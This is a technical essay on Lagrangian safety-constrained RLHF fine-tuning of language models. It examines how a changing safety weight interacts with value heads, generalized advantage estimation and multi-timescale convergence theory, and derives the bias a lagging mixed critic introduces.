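# Do Shifting Safety Weights Bias Value Estimates in Lagrangian Language Model Fine-Tuning?

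## How an adjustable safety weight enters language model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score works poorly when people want two things that conflict. For example, a complete, well-organised answer to "How do I become a serial killer?" follows the user's instruction better than a refusal does, but people don't want an assistant to give it.

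*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate human rankings of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which scores harmfulness, to the harmlessness rankings. Training then raises the reward while trying to hold the average cost under a limit. The safety weight λ sets how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of reward. The training procedure raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below.

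A good fixed weight is hard to guess. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed weights on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque under 25%. A weight of 0.1 was too weak for the swimming robot, which still used 32.8%. The same weight was far too strong for a running robot, whose reward fell from 2,989.5 with no penalty to −0.4. With a weight that adjusted during training, the running robot earned a reward of 1,547.1 and used 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

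Most of these training methods use a second learned component, the value head, to predict the score a half-written response will have when finished. If that score includes the safety weight, every change in the weight changes what the value head should predict.

### A response as a chain of choices

A language model writes a response $y = (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T)$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The context $s_t$ consists of the prompt and all tokens before $a_t$. The model is a rule $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ that gives each possible next token a probability, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule the policy, or sometimes the actor.

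In the setup of Dai and colleagues, the reward model and the cost model score only finished responses, so the last token receives the scores $R(x,y)$ and $C(x,y)$ and every earlier token receives zero from both. Training pushes the cost model's scores above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.

One further score does arrive at every token. It is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage of training:

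$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The log ratio, summed over each response and averaged over many responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets its weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual reasons for including this term. It preserves the quality of the language and discourages the model from over-optimising the reward model, which is only a stand-in for human opinion.

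### The constraint and its price

Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the model's responses minus the KL penalty, and $J_C(\theta)$ their expected cost. The training problem is

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

The limit applies to the average cost of responses. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero, but dropped this requirement because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee it. With an average, many good responses can offset a few bad ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a threshold of zero.

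To turn the constrained problem into something gradient methods can handle, the standard move is to write down its Lagrangian, here in the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses, with the KL penalty folded into $J_R$:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta) - d\bigr), \qquad \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\theta \, L(\theta,\lambda).$$

The multiplier λ is the safety weight. The policy is trained to maximise $L$, while λ is chosen to minimise it. If expected cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers $L$ without limit, so a policy that breaks the constraint can never be the solution. If expected cost is below $d$, $L$ is smallest at λ = 0, which removes the penalty. With λ fixed, training the policy is ordinary RLHF on the combined score $R - \lambda C$, because the remaining term $\lambda d$ does not depend on θ.

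The update for λ follows from one derivative. Since $\partial L/\partial \lambda = d - J_C(\theta)$, a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\bigr).$$

The maximum keeps the weight from going negative, which would reward harm. In practice the exact value of $J_C$ is unknown, so training estimates it with the average cost of a batch of sampled responses.

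Suppose λ is 1.0, the threshold is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The model writes four responses with costs 3, −1, 2 and 0. Their average cost is 1, which exceeds the threshold, so λ rises to 1.0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. Consider two candidate responses to some prompt, one with reward 5 and cost 3, the other with reward 2.9 and cost 1. At the old weight their combined scores are 2.0 and 1.9, so training favours the more harmful one. At the new weight the scores are 1.7 and 1.8, so training favours the less harmful one, even though the reward and cost models have not changed.

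Chittepu and colleagues describe the value of λ at the solution as a shadow price for harmfulness. If this value is above zero, expected cost sits exactly at the threshold, and λ measures how much reward the last unit of permitted cost adds. They also show that if the policy were always optimal for the current λ, expected cost would never rise as λ increased. A binary search would then be enough to find the right λ. Their method runs this search with the language model frozen, then uses the calibrated weight to score candidate responses.

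In fine-tuning, it is impractical to compute the best policy exactly for each λ. That policy has a closed form, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times $\exp((R-\lambda C)/\beta)$, but normalizing these products requires a sum over every possible response. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to alternate between improving the policy somewhat at the current λ and updating λ. Each update to λ is therefore based on a policy that is only partly adapted to the current λ.

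This alternation tends to overshoot. The update adds up past violations, so λ keeps climbing as long as cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling, and peaks when cost drops back to the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this pattern in a simulated robot task, where cost and λ kept oscillating a quarter of a cycle out of step. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, setting either the starting value of λ or its step size too high may reduce reward, and setting them too low may violate the constraint.

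### Value heads and advantages

If a 300-token response receives a single reward of 4 at the end, the reward alone doesn't show how much each token contributed. The value head (or critic) helps with this. It is a network output $V(s_t)$ that predicts, from the partial response, the total score still to come. It learns by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from sampled responses.

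The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out after it than the value head expected before it. There are two extreme ways to estimate that. One waits for the end of the response and subtracts the prediction from the score that actually arrived. This uses real outcomes, but it also charges each token with the luck of every token after it. The other looks a single step ahead and compares two predictions:

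$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is whatever score token $t$ received and $V$ is zero once the response is over. Using a later prediction in place of the real outcome is known as bootstrapping. It removes most of the luck, and in exchange it trusts the value head.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put a dial between the two extremes. With no discounting of later scores, their generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is

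$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} g^{\,l}\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le g \le 1.$$

They wrote the decay as λ, but we write it as $g$ here because λ already denotes the safety weight. Setting $g = 0$ leaves the one-step comparison. Setting $g = 1$ cancels all the intermediate predictions, leaving the observed total minus $V(s_t)$.

If a three-token response has a final score of 5 and no KL penalty, and the value head predicts 1, 2 and 2 before the three tokens, the one-step terms are 1, 0 and 3. The first token's advantage is 1 at $g = 0$, 4 at $g = 1$, and about 3.71 at $g = 0.95$. Setting $g$ to 0.95 is therefore nearly the same as setting it to 1 over three tokens, but not over a long response. For a token 100 places before the end, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and almost everything else in the estimate, apart from the KL terms, comes from the value head.

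The algorithm that most commonly uses these advantages is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It also clips the objective so that moving a token's probability more than a set fraction (such as 20%) from its value when the model wrote the response brings no further gain.

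### One value head or two

With two scores and a moving weight, there is a choice about what the value head should predict. A mixed critic is a single value head that learns the combined score directly:

$$V_{\text{mix}}(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,R - \lambda C \mid s\,].$$

Tessler and colleagues built their method this way. The approach is appealing because the penalty is part of the reward, so existing code needs almost no change. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-70m, by running PPO on reward minus weighted cost. In standard PPO, that means one value head for the combined signal. Their cost weight can change quickly because they apply the multiplier update ten times, with a step size of 0.5, between consecutive PPO updates. A batch whose average cost exceeds the threshold by 1 therefore adds 5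 to the weight, unless the weight reaches its ceiling first.

Separate critics are two value heads, $V_R$ for reward and $V_C$ for cost. Each yields its own GAE estimate, and λ comes in only afterwards:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{R} - \lambda_k\, \hat A_t^{C}.$$

Stooke and colleagues use separate reward and cost critics "since λ may change rapidly". They also divide the combined policy gradient by 1 + λ so that a large weight does not produce an enormous step. Safe RLHF and the PPO version in OmniSafe likewise update a reward critic and a cost critic.

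Because GAE is linear, the two designs give the same advantage for every token if $V_{\text{mix}}$ equals $V_R - \lambda V_C$ at the current λ. They differ when λ changes. Separate critics can use the new weight immediately because neither head was trained on the old one. A mixed critic's parameters still reflect the old weight, so it needs fresh data to adjust. Both designs also have to keep up with a changing policy, so separate critics can still make stale predictions.

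Tessler and colleagues compute the update of λ from the costs that sampled behaviour actually incurred, without a value head. A bad value prediction therefore affects λ only indirectly, by first changing the policy.

### Bias, noise and what reaches the policy

An estimate can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is error that averages out. If the true expected cost is 1.0, one batch might give 1.3 and the next 0.8, but the average over a thousand batches will be very close to 1.0. Bias is systematic error, which remains no matter how many samples are taken. Schulman and colleagues (2015) treat bias as more dangerous than noise because, even with unlimited data, it may leave the algorithm at a poor solution or keep it from converging at all.

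A biased value head does not always mean biased training, though. What changes the policy is its gradient, an average of advantages multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The prediction $V(s_t)$ enters the advantage as a baseline, fixed before the model picks token $t$. Any such baseline $b(s_t)$ contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, b(s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0,$$

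because the probabilities always sum to one. At $g = 1$ the value head appears only in this role. It could be wildly wrong and the gradient would still be right on average, only noisier.

Below $g = 1$, the estimate also includes the bootstrapped prediction $V(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the token the model picked. The harm from errors in this prediction depends on how they differ between tokens. Suppose $g = 0$ and neither of two possible next tokens ends the response. If the value head overrates both continuations by 1, the errors cancel when the tokens are compared. If it overrates only one of them by 1, training wrongly pushes the policy towards that token, and more data will not correct this. An outdated safety weight tends to produce uneven errors because it distorts the predicted value of a harmful continuation more than that of a mild one.

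How much this matters depends on how quickly the safety weight changes relative to the critic and the policy. Tessler and colleagues proved that their mixed design converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the safety weight slowest. Does language model training follow that ordering? If not, how large is the resulting error in the policy's gradient, and in which direction? Whatever the error, do the finished models keep their expected cost under the threshold?

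## What convergence theorems require of the learning speeds

The critic, the policy and the safety weight all learn from noisy samples, and what each should learn depends on the others. Convergence proofs for such systems come from stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that seek a solution through many small steps based on noisy measurements. The proofs depend on how large the steps are and how their sizes compare across the critic, the policy and the safety weight.

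### Step sizes that shrink at the right rate

Suppose an algorithm has one unknown, $u$, and updates it by

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \eta_k\,\bigl(f(u_k) + \text{noise}\bigr),$$

where $f(u)$ is the average direction of movement and equals zero at the solution. The classical theorems require step sizes with

$$\sum_k \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \eta_k^2 < \infty.$$

An infinite sum of step sizes lets the algorithm move any distance to reach the solution. Step sizes of $1/k^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so an algorithm that starts too far away might never reach it. A finite sum of squared step sizes makes the noise die out, because independent noise adds variance in proportion to the square of the step size.

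Steps of $1/k$ meet both conditions. They also produce the ordinary running average, in which the $k$-th number moves the average $1/k$ of the way toward that number. A constant step of 0.01 fails the second condition, so $u$ keeps fluctuating around the solution however long the run lasts. Steps of the form $k^{-p}$ meet both conditions when $0.5 < p \le 1$.

### Why the slow variable counts as fixed

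Now add a second unknown, $w$, that should move more slowly:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \eta^u_k\,\bigl(f(u_k,w_k) + \text{noise}\bigr), \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta^w_k\,\bigl(h(u_k,w_k) + \text{noise}\bigr).$$

Both step sequences satisfy the two conditions above, and in addition $\eta^w_k/\eta^u_k \to 0$. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, explain what the extra condition achieves. They rewrite the slow update as

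$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta^u_k \cdot \frac{\eta^w_k}{\eta^u_k}\,\bigl(h(u_k,w_k) + \text{noise}\bigr).$$

Both updates now have the same step size, $\eta^u_k$, but the update to $w$ is also multiplied by a factor that goes to zero. If we measure time in steps of $\eta^u_k$, then late in the run the pair behaves like the differential equations $\dot u = f(u,w)$ and $\dot w = 0$, with $w$ constant. If $u$ has a stable equilibrium $u^*(w)$ for each constant $w$, it converges to that equilibrium.

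Because $w$ changes more slowly than $u$, we can treat $u$ as already settled at $u^*(w)$. This leaves a single equation, $\dot w = h(u^*(w), w)$. If this equation also has a stable equilibrium, $u$ and $w$ both converge with probability one, given some conditions on smoothness and noise.

This proof requires the ratio of the slow step to the fast step to go to zero. With a fast step of $k^{-0.6}$ and a slow step of $k^{-0.9}$, for example, the ratio is $k^{-0.3}$, which is about 0.13 after a thousand iterations and 0.016 after a million. A slow step fixed at one thousandth of the fast step does not meet this requirement.

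The argument also depends on $u^*(w)$ changing smoothly with $w$. Chandak (2025), in *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, proves this when the fast update is a contraction, which means it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed proportion. Then $u^*(w)$ moves by at most a constant times the movement of $w$, and this acts as one more small error in the fast update.

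A mixed critic's resting point is $V_R - \lambda V_C$, which shifts whenever λ does. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) show that if the critic is linear in its parameters and the policy is held fixed, the ideal critic parameters move by at most $L_2\,|\Delta\lambda|$, where $L_2$ grows in proportion to the largest possible cost and threshold. A small learning rate for λ can therefore move the resting point as much as a large one if the cost scores are larger.

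### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Vivek Borkar introduced actor-critic learning with a constraint in 2005 and proved that it converges when the critic stores a separate value for every state. Shalabh Bhatnagar extended the proof to critics that compute values from features of a state, first alone in 2010 and then with K. Lakshmanan in 2012. These algorithms update the safety weight on the slowest timescale.

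Tessler and colleagues' Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) has the same structure. The critic has the highest learning rate, followed by the policy and then the safety weight. The mixed critic updates at every simulation step, using its own discounted value estimate for the next state, and the policy then shifts toward actions with higher estimated value.

Theorem 1 in their paper covers an algorithm without a critic, in which the policy learns from complete sampled outcomes and λ learns more slowly than the policy. If the step sizes meet the conditions above and the parameters and noise stay bounded, the policy and λ converge to a fixed point with probability one.

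This is a two-timescale result, a term researchers often use for Lagrangian methods in general, but an algorithm that also learns a critic needs a third speed. Theorem 2 covers that case by applying the argument twice. The critic settles while the policy and λ are effectively fixed, then the policy settles while the critic is accurate and λ is still effectively fixed, and λ moves last. Chow and colleagues need four speeds because their algorithm also learns the cost level beyond which outcomes count among the worst.

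The critic's part of the proof relies on its update being a contraction. This is true when the values are stored in a table, but it is not guaranteed in general when a neural network estimates them.

Convergence also doesn't imply that the final policy meets the constraint. For that, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of expected cost is feasible, or at or below the threshold. They need this assumption because, if the policy keeps breaking the limit, λ keeps rising and maximising $R - \lambda C$ becomes almost the same as minimising $C$. Gradient descent on cost ends at a local minimum, so the violation has to end if every local minimum is feasible. If one is not, the policy can get stuck there while λ grows forever or stops at a preset ceiling. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint then acts only as a regulariser, which pushes cost down but doesn't guarantee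 that the policy meets the limit.

Theorem 2 makes the corresponding assumption about the discounted cost that guides the critic and policy, because discounted and actual cost can have different minima. In language model training without discounting, the two costs are the same, so only the original assumption is needed. A model that refuses every request would probably meet most harm limits, so feasible policies exist, but the assumption is still hard to verify because it concerns every point where training could get stuck.

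In the experiments, three of the six robots were above their 25% torque limit after a million samples, by at most 1.7 percentage points. The other three ended below it, at 15.2%, 24% and 24.3%.

The theorem requires the critic to learn faster than the policy, but in these runs the critic's learning rate was $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, half of the policy's $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Only the safety weight λ followed the required order, with the slowest rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$. That rate decayed by a factor of $1 - 10^{-9}$, or 0.1% over a million applications, so it was practically constant. Learning rates are an imperfect measure of speed because gradients differ in size, but the results are better evidence for a slowly moving λ than for the full three-speed ordering.

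### What finite-time analyses add

The theorems so far describe what happens after infinitely many steps. Panda and Bhatnagar's 2023 analysis gives a rate for the three-speed algorithm, again with a mixed critic. They use step sizes proportional to $t^{-0.4}$ for the critic, $t^{-0.6}$ for the policy and $t^{-1}$ for the safety weight. The average squared error of the critic then has three parts, of order

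$$t^{-0.6}, \qquad t^{-0.4}\log t, \qquad t^{-0.4}.$$

The last part of the bound is the square of the policy's step divided by the critic's, so it depends on the gap between their speeds. A slower policy would shrink this part, but it would also bring the policy's speed closer to the safety weight's, which would make another part of the bound shrink more slowly. The exponents are a compromise between these two effects.

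The algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the squared policy gradient to $\epsilon$ plus an error that depends on how well the linear critic can represent the true values. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many samples.

This guarantee applies only to the best iterate so far, which need not be the last one. The gradient is that of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy at the current λ, and it can be zero while expected cost is above the limit. The best exponents also violate a condition of the classical theorem, because the squares of $t^{-0.4}$ have an infinite sum. The older proofs therefore don't establish convergence with probability one for the schedule with the proven rate.

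Two of the assumptions fit language models poorly. The proof assumes that the critic is linear in fixed features of the state, but fine-tuning a value network usually changes the features too. It also assumes uniform ergodicity, meaning that under any fixed policy the effect of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. Long-lasting effects are less of a concern for a language model than for a robot because prompts are independent, but the theorem is about long-run averages in a process that never ends. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is closer to the task of writing a response of limited length. It proves eventual convergence for a three-speed algorithm, without a rate, but it uses separate functions for each time step, whereas a language model uses one network for all positions.

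*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) covers the constraint. With a perfect critic, both the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ iterations, using a constant step for the policy and a step of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ for λ. Learned critics add a further error because the policy changes while they learn. The proof controls this error by making the critics learn much faster than the policy, so the bound depends on the ratio of their step sizes.

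Chandak's result covers the last iterate, which is usually what a developer wants. It applies to an easier problem, with a strongly concave objective, a linear equality constraint and no critic. The expected squared violation falls roughly as $k^{-1/4}$, with step sizes close to $k^{-0.5}$ for the solution and $k^{-0.75}$ for the multiplier, so reducing it tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many iterations. The proof requires the square of the slow step size to be no larger than the cube of the fast one, which is stricter than requiring the ratio of slow to fast to go to zero.

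In simulations, Chandak found that some schedules outside the theorem converged fastest, including one where both steps shrank as $k^{-0.5}$ and so kept a fixed ratio. But these schedules were also fragile, and in the linear test problem, raising the scale of the fast step from 0.1 to 0.5 could make runs diverge to values above $10^{200}$. So breaking a condition of a convergence theorem can be harmless or even helpful, but the theorem then no longer rules out such failures.

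### Reversing the critic and the policy

The critic usually learns faster than the policy, but Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) proved in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that an algorithm with the speeds reversed also converges. The usual order resembles policy iteration, which works out the value of a policy before improving it. Reversing the speeds makes the algorithm more like value iteration, in which the policy adapts fully to the current value estimates before they change. On a range of small grid worlds, the reversed algorithm did about as well as the usual one or slightly better.

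Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, added a constraint. In their method, the policy learns fastest, followed by the critic and then the safety weight. The number of samples needed to reduce the critic's average squared error to ε grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

In practice, the policy and critic in this algorithm learn at nearly proportional speeds. Their step sizes have the same power of $t$, and the policy's has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln t}$, which is only 3.7 after a million steps and would take about $10^{43}$ steps to reach 10. The paper's comparison also lists unconstrained algorithms that reach the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate without separating the critic's and policy's speeds, though Panda and Bhatnagar object that such algorithms lack a guarantee of long-run stability. Their own algorithm reaches its best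 rate at an exponent of 0.5, but its step sizes meet the classical conditions only above 0.5, so the best rate and the long-run guarantee require slightly different schedules.

Another weakness of the constrained proof is an assumption about its natural gradient, which rescales each policy step by the inverse of a matrix built from terms $\Psi\Psi^\top$, where Ψ is the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. The paper assumes that $x^\top\Psi\Psi^\top x \ge K\lVert x\rVert^2$ for some positive $K$, every vector $x$ and every action. This cannot hold with more than one policy parameter, because some nonzero $x$ is perpendicular to Ψ and makes the left side zero. The proof probably needs only a similar condition on an average over many actions, which could hold, but the theorem as written does not cover realistic policies.

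The experiments offer some separate support. Panda and Bhatnagar compared six constrained algorithms, some with the usual order and some with the reversed one, on three simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds each. All six eventually met the cost limit in two tasks. In the third, the only algorithm that failed used the usual order.

These results show that a critic that learns faster than the policy is sufficient for convergence under the stated assumptions, but not necessary. They do not show that the speed requirement can also be relaxed for the safety weight λ, which updates most slowly in every constrained algorithm discussed here.

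### When the step sizes stay constant

With constant step sizes, the algorithm approaches a neighbourhood of the solution and then keeps moving around in it, so convergence theorems can only guarantee that it gets close to the solution.

The linear case, where every average update is a linear function of the variables, is the best understood. *Finite-Time Analysis and Restarting Scheme for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2019) reports that the error falls exponentially until it reaches a ball whose size depends on both step sizes. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) report in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that, inside the ball, the variables settle into a stationary distribution, so they keep fluctuating but their statistics no longer change. Their average differs from the solution by an amount proportional to the step sizes, and the variance of each variable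 depends on its own step size.

Reinforcement learning with neural networks is not linear, and for nonlinear systems the ratio of the steps matters more. In a simple example, the fast variable closes a fraction $\eta_u$ of the gap to its resting point at each step, while the resting point moves away by $\eta_w s$, where $s$ is a constant. The gap $e$ then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\eta_u)\,e_k + \eta_w s, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad e = s\,\frac{\eta_w}{\eta_u}.$$

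With $s = 2$ and a slow step one tenth of the fast one, the gap is 0.2. Halving both steps leaves the gap at 0.2, because the steps affect it only through their ratio.

Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, prove a general bound with the same ingredient. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the mean squared error of both variables is at most of order

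$$\eta_u + \left(\frac{\eta_w}{\eta_u}\right)^2.$$

These convergence theorems assume that the variables stay in a bounded region and that each moves towards its resting point at a guaranteed rate. The noise in the updates may depend on the current parameters, which suits reinforcement learning, where a changing policy generates its own data.

In a linear system, a smaller slow step makes the slow variable more accurate, until an error of order $\eta_u^2$ remains. Lamouri and colleagues constructed a nonlinear example in which the error stays of order $\eta_u$ even when the slow step is very small. Lowering only the learning rate of the safety weight λ may therefore leave λ inaccurate, because noise in the faster variables still affects it.

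If the ratio is fixed, the squared ratio in Lamouri and colleagues' bound doesn't shrink as both steps become smaller. The actual error may still shrink, because the bound allows for the slow variable moving at full speed, whereas its average movement near a solution is small. They prove that their bound has the right order only when $\eta_w \le \eta_u^{1.5}$, and in that range the squared ratio is no larger than $\eta_u$.

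Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, examine what happens near the solution. For small steps and a small ratio between them, the average error is

$$\eta_u b_0 + \eta_w b_1 + \frac{\eta_w^2}{\eta_u} b_2$$

plus smaller terms, where $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ depend on the problem and not on the steps. At a fixed ratio, all three terms are proportional to $\eta_u$, so halving both steps halves the leading error. Averaging over a longer run does not remove it. Combining two runs can. Twice the average from the run with halved steps, minus the average from the original run, cancels the leading term.

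This more favourable result requires stronger assumptions. The variables must already be concentrated near the solution, and the algorithm must not influence the data it receives. A critic that evaluates a frozen policy can satisfy the second assumption, but a language model that trains on its own responses does not.

Neither nonlinear result covers three learning speeds. Under both, a policy and a safety weight with similar speeds could still circle the solution without settling, a problem that optimistic updates are meant to fix. With constant learning rates, this theory supports at most convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the learning rates and their ratio.

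### A checklist for a training run

No finite run can satisfy a condition about infinite sums, but developers can check how closely their training resembles the setting of the theorems.

| Condition | What the theorems assume | What to check in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking steps | Infinite sum, finite sum of squares | Whether the learning rates decay; constant rates give a neighbourhood at best |
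| Slow safety weight | λ is slowest, and its step shrinks relative to the others | How far λ moves between policy updates, and whether the policy has time to adapt |
| Critic and policy speeds | Usually a separation, in either order | Learning rates, numbers of updates and gradient sizes for both |
| Slow-moving critic target | Small shifts in the ideal predictions | For a mixed critic, the change in λ times the typical cost, compared with the critic's prediction error |
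| A critic that settles | A table of values or fixed linear features | Whether prediction error levels off when the policy and λ are frozen |
| Bounded variables | Parameters and λ stay within set limits | Whether λ reaches its ceiling while cost is still too high; Chow and colleagues double the ceiling in that case |
| Representative data | Samples from the current policy, with quickly fading memory | How many updates reuse the same responses, and whether prompts are independent |
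| Attainable limit | Every local minimum of cost is feasible | Whether training on cost alone gets below the threshold from several starting points |
| Relevant guarantee | Convergence, a good best iterate or a neighbourhood, depending on the theorem | Whether the guarantee applies to the checkpoint that the developer will deploy |

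## Calculating the error when a value head follows a moving mixed reward

The convergence theorems treat the safety weight as fixed while the critic learns. In an actual run the weight keeps moving, so a mixed critic is always chasing a target that has just changed. We can work out how far behind it falls. The calculation is our own, not a published theorem, and it assumes that:

- The policy stays fixed, so each partial response $s$ has an unchanging expected reward $V_R(s)$ and expected cost $V_C(s)$.
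- The critic can represent the correct values exactly.
- Each update closes the same fraction κ of the gap between every prediction and its target.
- All responses have the same length.
- The only score is $R - \lambda C$, which arrives at the last token. (The KL penalty doesn't involve λ, so we leave it out.)
- The critic learns from the scores that finished responses received, not from its own later predictions.

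### The size and sign of the lag

Suppose each round of training starts by changing the weight by Δ. The policy then generates a batch of responses, which are scored using the new weight λ. The advantages are computed using the critic from before this batch, and the critic then trains on the batch.

The correct prediction is $V_R(s) - \lambda V_C(s)$. If the critic currently predicts $V_R(s) - \tilde\lambda V_C(s)$, with an older weight $\tilde\lambda$, then closing a fraction κ of the gap has the same effect as moving $\tilde\lambda$ towards λ:

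$$\tilde\lambda_{k+1} = \tilde\lambda_k + \kappa\,(\lambda_k - \tilde\lambda_k).$$

The lag $\ell_k = \lambda_k - \tilde\lambda_k$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-\kappa$ when the critic trains and grows by Δ when the weight next moves:

$$\ell_{k+1} = (1-\kappa)\,\ell_k + \Delta, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad \lambda - \tilde\lambda = \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}.$$

$\tilde\lambda$ is a weighted average of past safety weights whose average age is $1/\kappa$ updates. With κ = 0.05, the critic reflects the weight from about 20 updates ago. If λ stops moving, the gap between $\tilde\lambda$ and λ halves in about 14 updates and falls to a tenth in 45, so a run in which λ settles ends without this kind of error.

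Subtracting the correct value from the prediction gives the value error:

$$\bigl(V_R - \tilde\lambda V_C\bigr) - \bigl(V_R - \lambda V_C\bigr) = \frac{\Delta}{\kappa}\,V_C(s).$$

The error's sign depends on whether λ is rising or falling and on whether the expected cost is positive or negative. Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmless responses negative costs, so expected costs of both signs occur.

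| | Expected cost above zero | Expected cost below zero |
|---|---|---|
| λ rising | Prediction too high | Prediction too low |
| λ falling | Prediction too low | Prediction too high |

While λ rises, the critic understates the gap in value between harmful and harmless continuations, so training is less cautious than the current weight warrants. While λ falls, the critic overstates the gap, and training is more cautious than it should be at that weight.

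Some algorithms, including Panda and Bhatnagar's, subtract the threshold $d$ from the cost before applying the weight. The value error is then $(\Delta/\kappa)(V_C - d)$. The extra constant shifts every prediction by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison between two possible next tokens, as long as responses have the same length.

### When the lag reaches the policy

At $g = 1$, the critic enters the advantage only through the baseline $V(s_t)$. Error in this baseline doesn't bias the gradient, so a lagging weight makes the gradient noisier but leaves it unbiased.

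The extra noise can be small. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 around their expected value, the mean squared advantage with a correct critic is 4. A value error of 0.6 raises it to $4 + 0.6^2 = 4.36$, an increase of 9%.

The baseline argument is exact for the first PPO update on a fresh batch but only approximate for later ones, because PPO may clip them. Whether PPO clips a token's update depends on the sign of its advantage, which a bad baseline can flip. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction between baseline error and clipping in a small eight-step task in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. With 64 updates on each batch, the interaction was about five times larger for a slow critic than for a fast one. With 16 updates, the policy never moved far enough for clipping to start.

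Below $g = 1$, later predictions enter the advantage too. Let $N$ be the number of tokens still to come after token $t$. Writing out the GAE sum and collecting the terms for each prediction gives

$$\hat A_t = g^N (R - \lambda C) \;+\; (1-g)\sum_{l=1}^{N} g^{\,l-1}\, V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

The observed score, which uses the current safety weight, has weight $g^N$. The later predictions, which reflect the lagged safety weight, have a combined weight of $1 - g^N$.

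Now average over all the ways the response could continue after token $a_t$. Let $Q_R$ and $Q_C$ be the expected reward and cost once the policy has chosen that token. Because the policy is fixed, the average of $V_R(s_{t+l})$ over continuations is just $Q_R$, however far ahead we look, and the same goes for cost. The expected advantage is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat A_t \mid s_t, a_t\bigr] = Q_R - \lambda_{\text{eff}}\,Q_C - V(s_t), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = g^N \lambda + (1-g^N)\,\tilde\lambda.$$

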